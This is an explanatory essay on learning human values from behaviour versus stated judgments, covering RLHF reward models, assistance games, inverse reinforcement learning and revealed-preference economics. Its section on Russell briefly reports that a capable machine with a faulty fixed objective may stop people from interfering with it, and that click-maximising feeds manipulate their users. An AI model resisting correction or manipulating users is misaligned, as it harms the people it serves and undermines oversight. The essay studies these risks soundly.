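# Should AI learn human values from implicit signals or from stated judgments?

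## What implicit signals and stated judgments are

An AI system that acts for someone can learn what that person wants by asking them or by watching what they do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have refused but never mentioned. An agent that looked at the traveller's past bookings might have noticed that they usually pay extra for a short connection. It might also have found a run of long layovers from years when the traveller was short of money, and wrongly concluded that they don't mind long layovers.

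The instruction in this example is a stated judgment, which is an answer, rating, comparison or instruction that a person gives to say what they prefer or value. The booking history is an implicit signal, which is anything a person does or undergoes that a system uses as evidence of their values, though the person did not offer it as a judgment. Economists call a preference inferred from a person's choices a revealed preference.

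### From instructions to heartbeats

The common signals range from fully deliberate to involuntary. An instruction is the most deliberate, because the person has to put the wish into words. A rating (four stars for this itinerary) takes less thought, and a pairwise comparison, in which the assistant shows two itineraries and asks which is better, usually takes even less. When the traveller makes a choice, such as booking a flight, the aim is to fly, and whatever the assistant learns is a by-product. The same is true when the traveller edits a draft itinerary by hand or sends a follow-up message asking for something that lands before midnight. A click takes almost no effort. Few people deliberately control their reading time, the seconds an itinerary stays on the screen, and gaze is even harder to control. Reaction time and bodily responses (a frown, a faster pulse) are the least deliberate,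 since the person may not know that they gave any signal. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists gaze, facial expressions and the brain's electrical response to errors as feedback that people give unintentionally.

The order is rough, and signals near the middle are hard to classify as implicit or stated. A pairwise comparison is a report ("B is better") that takes the form of a choice. A thumbs-up is also a report, but people press it on impulse. Metz and colleagues point out that when the button is optional, a press probably means the person felt strongly, which makes it hard to interpret the lack of a press.

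The word "implicit" has two meanings in this literature. For Metz and colleagues, feedback is explicit when a system can use it directly, like a button press or a slider setting, and implicit when a statistical model has to interpret it first. Under that scheme, a person who tells a household robot "I was not satisfied" gives implicit feedback, although they plainly mean it as a judgment. The definition above instead classifies feedback by the person's purpose, regardless of how hard it is to decode.

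Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, dissolve the border altogether, at least mathematically. They treat everything a person does as picking one option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of things the person could have done, with better options more likely:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward, by the person's own values, of the machine behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option (at zero they pick at random). In a comparison, the set of options is the two items on the screen. When someone switches a robot off, the set is "switch off" and "do nothing", and the robot should infer that what it was about to do was worse than stopping. A sentence counts as a choice among everything the person could have said.

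The formula still leaves one practical difference between comparisons and most behaviour. In a comparison, the system knows exactly what the person turned down, but with most behaviour the designer has to guess the set of options. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, an agent that sees a long layover in the traveller's history does not know whether the flight with the short one had sold out.

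### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Pairwise comparisons matter because developers use them in a standard method for training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives a single number as a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

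The link between numbers and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it gives the probability that a person prefers A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

which is the formula of Jeon and colleagues with two options and $\beta = 1$. Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. It then predicts that people pick A about 73% of the time. Training applies a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the pick the person actually made: about 0.31 if they picked A, about 1.31 if they picked B. The training algorithm adjusts the model to shrink the average penalty over all the pairs.

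The formula uses only the gap between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. A reward score is therefore not an amount of value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device", but adds that people often find comparisons easier than scores and make them more reliably. Lambert points out that the winning answer may only be the less wrong of two wrong answers. Some early projects let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced the mark to a win or loss before training.

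This arithmetic works even if nobody asked the person for a judgment. The image generator Midjourney shows users several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that companies like this use the selections in RLHF. A user who selects a picture may just want that picture. A developer could also enter a clicked headline as the winner and a skipped one as the loser, and the training would work the same way.

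### What the signals are supposed to be evidence of

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, is the best-known advocate of learning from behaviour. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour". He favours this approach because people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a fixed and faulty objective may act to stop anyone interfering with it.

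Russell and his collaborators made the idea precise in assistance games. A person and a robot act in the same environment with the same goal, which is for the person to do well, but only the person knows what doing well means. The robot starts with a probability distribution over what it could mean and updates that distribution as it observes the person's actions. Under the model's assumptions, the robot gains nothing by preventing the person from switching it off, because it accounts for the chance that it is wrong.

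"Behaviour" has a broad meaning in this proposal. The person in an assistance game knows that the robot is there and may act in order to teach it, so Russell is not setting conduct against speech. He does treat an instruction as only further evidence of what the person wants, whereas older designs treated it as the goal itself. He does not defend counting clicks either, and warns that a feed built to maximise clicks will learn to change its users so that their clicking becomes more predictable. The basic game's assumption that people know their own objective is a weaker point. Russell mentions variants that drop this assumption, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes it.

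Preferences are also only one of the things a designer might aim at. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets, and on the flight errand they come apart:

| Target | The agent does what... | On the flight errand, it might... |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | buy the lowest fare, whatever the layover |
| Expressed intentions | the person means | buy the lowest fare with a bearable layover |
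| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows they prefer | buy the sort of flight the traveller usually books |
| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | avoid an airport that closes overnight, which the traveller does not know |
| Interests | is best for the person, objectively speaking | put sleep ahead of a small saving |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines that | take the flight's emissions into account |

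Stated judgments bear most directly on the top two rows and implicit signals on the third. No signal directly reveals the bottom three. Gabriel says a designer has to apply a corrective filter to get from observed to informed preferences, so the method no longer rests on observation alone. A filter is also needed to get to a reflective preference, which is what a person would want after thinking it over and may differ from both their impulse and their first answer.

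Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences have any authority over what a machine should do. People want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They also have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. And people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may come to want little. Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, which leaves the difficulty of choosing those principles. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that he defines values too vaguely for anyone to build on. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding those that are merely means to something else.

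### The case for watching and the case for asking

The most common argument for implicit signals is that people cannot fully state what they want. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) argues that people probably cannot completely express their preferences about broad matters, and may lack conscious access to some of them. Experiments with simple gambles have also found that people struggle to put their preferences into a written prompt. Stated judgments are also expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that a serious collection of human comparisons costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and treats a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. Many newcomers use AI-generated judgments instead. Chatbot users seldom rate answers, but they leave follow-up messages and other traces whenever they use the service.

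People may also answer strategically. If a system will act on the answers of a whole group, each member has a reason to exaggerate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which several people each choose among options while a robot watches, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. A person can mislead the robot by choosing something they do not want, but they then have to live with that choice, which reduces the incentive to mislead. A false survey answer usually has no such consequence. This advantage of choices over answers is limited, because people who know that a machine is learning from their behaviour can perform for it, as they can in this game.

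Implicit signals can mislead because behaviour also reflects habit, error and temptation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect their values. The choice formula above treats mistakes as random noise, which a system can average out with enough data. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people make systematic mistakes, such as responding to how an option is framed and misjudging very small and very large probabilities. More data will not remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction, and a system that treats it as noise will learn it as a preference.

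Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and a record of choices leaves out the reasons. This seems to me too easily overlooked in practice. One traveller avoids layovers because of a bad back, another because a child is waiting at home. Their bookings look identical until the second traveller brings the child along and no longer has that reason to avoid layovers, but either could have explained their reason in a single sentence.

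Stated judgments can also be distorted. Lambert reports that raters tend to favour long or flattering answers and give too much weight to an answer's opening. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

### Values without a definition

Much of the research that might settle the question leaves values undefined. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment, the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values. Preferences were used in place of values in 82%, and principles in 9%. About 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% did not identify whose values were at issue.

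The reviewers found their sample by following citations to four well-known papers, all closely tied to training language models and other systems on human preferences, so a high count for preferences was likely from the start. Two reviewers annotated each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined value. That is not much better than chance given how lopsided the answers were (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so "most" is safer than "79%". *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) searched a general database instead and analysed 172 papers. It looked for definitions of value alignment rather than of value, and found them diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

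The review by Smart and colleagues also shows how easily the two kinds of evidence are conflated. Its scoring sheet offered a choice between "revealed preferences" and "prescribed principles", and papers in which paid raters judged pairs of answers counted towards preferences. A rater's considered judgment would therefore be classified with a user's idle click.

### The problem of the criterion

To judge which of two signals is better, we need a criterion, which is an outcome to check both against. Ellis and Huang gave one AI agent a person's earlier choices between lotteries and another agent the person's written instructions. The agents matched 74% and 71% of the person's later choices, respectively. Because later choices were the criterion, the result shows how well each agent predicted choices. If people choose out of habit, an agent that copies the habit will do well on this test. Reward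 models face the same limit. When developers test one on comparisons held back from training, a good result shows that it predicts more comparisons of that sort.

To test which signal better shows what a person values, a researcher could compare each one with the person's later ratings, regret or reflective preference. Regret and reflective preference come closer than ratings to what the person values, but the researcher can learn about them only by asking people or watching what they undo, so the test relies on the same kinds of evidence it is meant to judge. The signal that better predicts what a person will do may also not be the one that better shows what the person values. For example, an agent may correctly predict that the traveller would click on the cheapest fare, even if the traveller would later regret the flight.

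## What behaviour can and cannot reveal to a learning algorithm

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring what people value from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse method infers the reward function from the behaviour.

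### From actions to a reward

A system first records what a person did and in what situation, such as a driver turning left at a particular junction in particular traffic. The designer then assumes a rule that links reward to action, for example that drivers usually take the route they like best. Finally, an algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of this method. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the quality of its suggested routes improved by 16–24%.

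Copying the drivers would be simpler, but a copy works only in situations like the recorded ones. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics, where a method called dynamic discrete choice infers preferences using much the same mathematics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so there is little record of how Danes buy cars when the tax is low. Economists inferred car buyers' preferences from purchases under the high tax, then simulated what the same people would do under other taxes. This works only if the inferred preferences are close to the real ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, similarly note that a wrong reward function may be good enough for an AI to imitate someone, but not to find out what they want.

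The usual rule linking reward to action is the noisy-choice formula of Jeon and colleagues, known as Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta R(a)}$$

As before, $\beta$ stands for the person's reliability. When actions have later consequences, we replace the reward $R(a)$ of a single action with the total reward the person can expect after taking $a$, reducing each later reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula on the grounds that, if we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, it describes those choices while assuming as little else as possible. A larger shortfall means a lower $\beta$.

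### Three people who choose cake

Suppose a canteen offers cake and fruit, and someone picks cake on 73% of days. Write $\Delta R$ for the reward of cake minus the reward of fruit. The rule gives

$$P(\text{cake}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta R}} = 0.73, \quad \text{so} \quad \beta \Delta R \approx 1$$

The lunches tell us the product of the two numbers and nothing about either one separately. At least three quite different people fit:

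| $\beta$ | $\Delta R$ | The person | Predicted share of cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | mildly prefers cake and chooses fairly steadily | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | prefers cake more strongly but chooses more erratically | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | prefers fruit and systematically picks the wrong dish | 73% |

An assistant that orders lunch should get cake for the first two people and fruit for the third.

Confusing the first two is mostly harmless. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong value of $\beta$, as long as it is positive, scales all the rewards by the same factor and so preserves their order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same fact to handle demonstrators whose randomness differs from what the algorithm assumes. But the size of $\beta$ matters when a system has to weigh people's preferences against each other. If it can order only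 one dessert for two people who disagree, it needs to know whose preference is stronger.

Noise in people's choices is useful because it can show how strong their preferences are. Someone who picks cake every day shows that they prefer it, but not by how much. The same paper excludes perfectly consistent experts for this reason.

Observing more lunches would make the estimate of 73% more precise, but it would not distinguish the three people. Adding cheese and pie to the menu would help a little. If $\beta$ is the same for every dish, the choices show the relative sizes of the gaps between dishes, although the whole ranking could still be reversed.

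The 27% of fruit days may not be mistakes at all. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute such variation to things the person could see and the analyst could not, such as a stale cake. On that reading the person chose correctly every day, and the formula for the choice probabilities is the same. (Economists have a parallel argument over which choices to count as mistakes.)

### Why simplicity does not settle it

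*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an algorithm cannot rule out the third person in the table just by preferring simple explanations, even though most people would dismiss that person as far-fetched.

They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is everything that turns rewards into actions, including skills, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's policy $\pi$, a full account of what they do in every situation:

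$$p(R) = \pi$$

The algorithm observes a person's behaviour, $\pi$, and has to recover their reward function, $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows $\pi$ perfectly, so further observation cannot help. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and does what the person does. The algorithm cannot choose a safe plan either, because for any plan, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes that plan at least half as bad as the worst mistake available.

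This much is unsurprising, since the algorithm has assumed nothing about the planner. The usual remedy in machine learning is to favour simple hypotheses, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both $p$ and $R$. They then exhibit three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just carries out $\pi$.
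- The person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner picks whatever has the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs a program for $\pi$ plus a line or two of code. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because running one yields $\pi$.

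If we reverse both parts of the correct pair $(p, R)$, the person wants the opposite of what they really want and pursues it backwards. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged. The third person in the table is the first with both parts reversed. The reversed pair is also about as simple as the correct one, because a minus sign adds almost nothing to the length of a program.

These results hold for any programming language in which operations like flipping a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably longer than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd. Their evidence is that a sensible planner has to include a great many particular biases. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and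 the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture seems plausible, but even if it is false, an algorithm that finds a person's values and their exact opposite equally likely has learned very little.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a less artificial case. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a full house, which only one possible hand of his would beat. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The rewards for the outcome are exactly opposite under the two motives, but she calls either way.

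### Assumptions that would break the tie

The theorem applies to an algorithm that assumes nothing beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as a mistake, since observation alone cannot supply them.

The mildest assumption is that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that people choose what they prefer more often than not. This rules out the third person. It is easy to believe about lunch, because someone who dislikes cake would hardly eat it most days, but harder to believe about cigarettes, or about an app that someone opens forty times a day and wishes they didn't. A designer could allow for exceptions, but would then need to know which choices they are, and the person's behaviour does not show this.

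Another approach is to write known biases into the planner. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulated people to compare an algorithm that was given the type of bias with one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model harmed the algorithm's inferences far more than the biases did. In one case, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a poor reward nearby because a much better one is too far ahead for them to consider. The algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. An algorithm with the right model can even learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, probably for the same reason that noise helped in the cake example.

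But the designer has to get the list of biases right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that any such list depends on the current state of psychology and may leave out something important. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions learning the planner from data as an alternative. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations across many similar tasks, and found it difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

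Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume resource rationality, which means that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. This assumption counts against the backwards planner, which would do all the work of finding the best option and then choose the worst. It also gives more weight to choices that people make after longer thought, and the time a choice took may itself be informative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that the assumption may solve the problem. This caution seems right, because Armstrong and Mindermann had already shown that penalising explanations for slow computation does not remove the absurd ones. The assumption that people use their limited resources to get what they want does rule out the backwards planner. It is believable in general, but a designer can't use it to work out whether a particular habit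 is a sensible shortcut or one the person would like to be rid of.

The remaining way to get normative assumptions is to ask people. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity. But those assumptions are not very stable. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A system that asks people also depends on stated judgments for the assumptions it could not learn from behaviour.

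### How far a small error can move the answer

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that any rule assumed to link people's values to their behaviour will be misspecified, meaning at least partly wrong. Designers could accept this and improve their models over time if a slightly wrong rule gave only a slightly wrong reward function. Two groups have studied whether it does, and they disagree.

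Skalse and Abate are pessimistic about what an algorithm can learn from behaviour. They measure the distance between two reward functions by comparing how the functions rank possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the functions are almost unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor, however small the error, there is no guarantee that the distance between the learned reward function and the true one will be below 0.5. Published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary a good deal, so the error in practice would not be tiny.

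For example, someone can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a shop on the way. Stopping brings a reward $a$ on arrival at the shop and a reward $b$ one step later, so it is worth $a + \gamma b$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the person stops 73% of the time, then (with $\beta = 1$) stopping is worth 1. The person's real discount factor is 0.90, but the algorithm assumes 0.91.

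One answer that fits is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Another is $a = -181$ and $b = 200$, because $-181 + 0.91 \times 200 = 1$. With the correct discount factor, the second answer makes the stop worth $-181 + 0.90 \times 200 = -1$. An algorithm that chose it would have learned a reward function under which the person should avoid the shop.

An error about how the world works can do the same. Suppose a person on an icy grid tries to step right, and is equally likely to land on each of three squares, the one directly to the right and the diagonals on either side of it. A reward of 1 for every square gives an average of 1, as does a reward of −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. On ice the two reward functions produce identical behaviour. If an algorithm learns the second one and then acts on dry ground, where steps land as intended, it will avoid stepping right.

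An obvious objection to both examples is that nobody's values resemble rewards like −181 and 200. Skalse and Abate accept that their analysis concerns the worst case, where a single bizarre counterexample is enough to defeat a guarantee. Ruling out bizarre reward functions in advance might restore some guarantees, but the designer would have to be sure that the true reward function wasn't among them.

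Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too have a negative result. When actions vary continuously, then for any set of demonstrations there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes and whose reward function is nevertheless very far from the one the algorithm infers. But this person has to be peculiar at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely by chance. For better-behaved cases they prove an upper limit on the average error:

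$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c} D$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}$ and $\theta^*$ are the numbers that describe the inferred and true reward functions. $D$ measures how far the model's predicted action probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising some reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. When the assumption holds, a better model of people lowers the upper bound on the error.

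Hong and colleagues tested this on small grids and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The simulated players were short-sighted, overconfident about their control, or still learning the game. The researchers also built a model from the games of ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. In every test, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model came closer to the player's actual behaviour.

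These tests were fairly easy. The algorithm had to infer a single number in each test, such as the position of the landing pad, and the ten players included colleagues of the researchers. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs count as close on that measure, although they reward opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

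The shop example shows how both groups can be right. If every reward is between −10 and 10, using a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90 changes the value of the stop by at most 0.1. An error of that size can reverse a preference weaker than 0.1, but not a strong one. Hong and colleagues derive a limit for short-sighted people that likewise grows with the largest possible reward and with the error in the discount factor. This is reassuring for an assistant that orders lunch, but less so for a system that pursues the learned reward hard in unfamiliar conditions, because small errors in the reward can then have large effects.

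The algorithm gives no warning when its rule is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that under a wrong rule the calculation still returns a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's own.

### Gaps in the record

Recent papers examine more specific errors, several of which arise because the record leaves something out. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider settings such as healthcare, where a doctor's decision can look poor because the file lacks something the doctor saw at the time. A standard algorithm will then infer misleading rewards. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. This is a useful way to find gaps in a record, but it assumes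 that the doctor chose well, and a real mistake can look the same in the data as a missing observation.

A person's beliefs are also hidden. Someone may choose the cake because they wrongly think it contains no sugar. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies AI agents rather than people, and treats an agent's beliefs about how the world works as only partly revealed by its behaviour. The agent could therefore act in a range of ways once conditions change.

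People's choices also change as they learn. A new employee may try everything in the canteen before settling on a favourite, and an algorithm that treats the first month's choices as settled taste will misjudge what the employee likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling people's errors assumed that their way of choosing stays fixed, and studies how to drop that assumption.

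Finally, values that usually go together are hard to separate. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn how much weight an agent gives to each of several values, which the designers had to list in advance. They tested the method on two simulations, one about firefighters and one about route choice on roads modelled on Shanghai's. Correlations among the values made the route problem harder. If the safe roads are also the fast ones, a driver's routes cannot show whether the driver cares about safety or speed.

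### Statements need a model of the speaker

A defender of implicit signals can reply that stated judgments have the same problem. Saying "I prefer cake" is also an action, and a listener has to assume something about how the speaker's words relate to their values. Jeon and colleagues treat a sentence as one more choice from a set, with a grounding function that translates each option into machine behaviour. A sentence needs a lot of translation, while a choice between two robot movements on a screen needs none.

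A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey the literal instruction by never moving. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. The robot can work this out only if it considers what else the speaker might have said and assumes that the speaker chose sensibly. Praise and blame also need interpreting. In experiments, people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected. A thumbs-down may therefore mean "worse than usual" rather than "bad", and a system that treats it as an absolute score will learn the wrong thing.

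Formally, the reply is correct that asking people questions does not avoid the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy $\pi$ covers everything a person does, including speaking, so their theorem also applies to a person who always says the opposite of what they mean.

However, it is safer to assume that people usually mean roughly what they say about their own lunch than that their lunches reflect what they value, and a listener who is unsure can ask a follow-up question. People can also describe their own mistakes. "I keep buying the cake and wish I didn't" is evidence about the planner as well as the reward, and specifically about whether $\beta$ is negative. Behaviour occasionally provides similar evidence, as when someone asks the canteen to stop selling them cake, but most of what a system records, such as purchases and clicks, does not.

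## Why economists doubt that choices reveal welfare

Economists argued about inferring values from behaviour long before computer scientists did. Their debate centres on revealed preference theory, which began as a description of consistent shopping choices and became the standard way to measure welfare, or how well off people are.

### From consistent shopping to welfare

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that made no reference to satisfaction or anything else in the shopper's mind. It needed only a consistency condition on purchases, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a shopper buys basket $A$ at prices $p$, when a different basket $B$ would have cost no more. If the shopper buys $B$ on another day, at prices $q$, then $A$ must cost more than $B$ that day:

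$$p \cdot A \ge p \cdot B \quad \Rightarrow \quad q \cdot A > q \cdot B$$

For example, on Monday cake costs £3 and fruit costs £2, and a shopper spends £8 on two cakes and one piece of fruit. They could have bought one cake and two pieces of fruit for £7, so they have revealed a preference for the basket with more cake. On Tuesday cake costs £2 and fruit costs £3. If the shopper now spends £8 on the basket with more fruit, they break the axiom, because they could have bought the basket with more cake for £7.

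Later economists extended the condition to rule out longer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. A shopper who meets the extended condition behaves as if they had ranked every basket and always bought the highest-ranked one they could afford. This does not mean that the purchases are good for them, since someone who buys forty cigarettes a day can also meet the condition.

To infer welfare from consistent choices, economists assume that the ranking behind people's purchases also represents their true interests. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) observe in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that economists almost always make this assumption when they evaluate policies. Thoma (2026) explains in *The precision fallacy* that the assumption is appealing because it lets economists avoid paternalism by deferring to people's own judgments about what is good for them.

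Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe two ways to understand deference to people's choices. We might treat choices as evidence of what people are after, or respect them simply because people made them. Bernheim traces the idea of defining welfare by choice to the origins of the theory. A developer who trains a system on clicks usually needs choices to be evidence, since the aim is to learn what users want and then give them things they have never clicked on.

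### Choices that are poor evidence

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone acting from sympathy helps a stranger because the stranger's suffering upsets them, and helping makes them feel better. Someone acting from commitment helps because they think the suffering is wrong, although they could comfortably ignore it. A person acting from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for themselves, so their choice is poor evidence of their welfare even though they made no mistake.

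Sen later discussed social norms, which can lead a guest who would enjoy an apple to politely leave the last one in the bowl, but take one if there are two. A record of what the guest ate would seem to show that they preferred nothing to an apple one day and an apple to nothing the next. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, credit Sen with showing that behaviour can break the usual axioms and still be rational. An assistant that saw only the polite refusal would conclude that the guest did not like apples.

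The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only if we also know what the person believes. For example, Beshears and colleagues cite surveys in which workers, on average, rated their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Some workers who put all their retirement savings into their employer's shares may therefore have been trying to avoid risk, even though their choice suggests that they enjoy it.

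Hausman also has a demanding definition of preference, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. On this definition, someone prefers one thing to another if they rank it higher after thinking about everything they consider relevant. Such a preference is much closer to a considered judgment than to a click. But Hausman denies that satisfying people's preferences is the same as making them well off, since they may have false beliefs or care about things other than their own good.

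Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which people's choices are especially likely to diverge from their interests: they passively accept a default, the decision is complex, they have little experience, someone is marketing to them, or the costs and benefits fall at different times. Their best evidence concerns defaults. At four American companies, new employees originally had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, and 25–43% were in it six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, 86–96% were in the plan after six months. An algorithm that treated enrolment as a revealed preference would infer that most workers disliked saving under the old rule and liked it under the new one.

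People's choices also change with experience. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years. Each time someone pays a fee, their chance of paying the same fee the next month falls by a third. If they had thought the convenience of paying late was worth the fee, they would presumably have kept doing it.

When the drawbacks and benefits of a choice come at different times, the same person can have two conflicting revealed preferences. Beshears and colleagues describe someone who counts anything that happens later at half its value. An investment takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period afterwards. Well in advance, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the investment is worth $-2 + 3 = 1$ and the person plans to make it. When the time comes, the effort is immediate, so the investment is worth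 $-4 + 3 = -1$ and the person puts it off.

What people say about their savings can also differ from what they do. At one company, two-thirds of the workers surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those workers planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. It would still be odd to conclude that they were content with their savings. Beshears and colleagues argue that economists should give some weight to what people say about their preferences, without taking it at face value.

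### Assumptions that no choice can test

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that these problems would remain even if people were perfectly rational and we could observe every choice they might make. People may care about which options they have, as well as which one they end up with, and we cannot tell from their choices how much the available options matter to them.

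Suppose someone is tempted by candy. An apple is worth 3 to them when it is the only option. When both are on offer, the candy is worth 2 and the apple only 1, because resisting the candy is unpleasant. They always take the candy when they can, yet they would be better off if it were not there. We could try to find this out by letting them choose in advance whether candy will be on offer. But some people would feel weak if they hid the candy from themselves, so they would never do it, even though they would be happier if someone else did. Their choices therefore look exactly like those of a person who simply likes candy.

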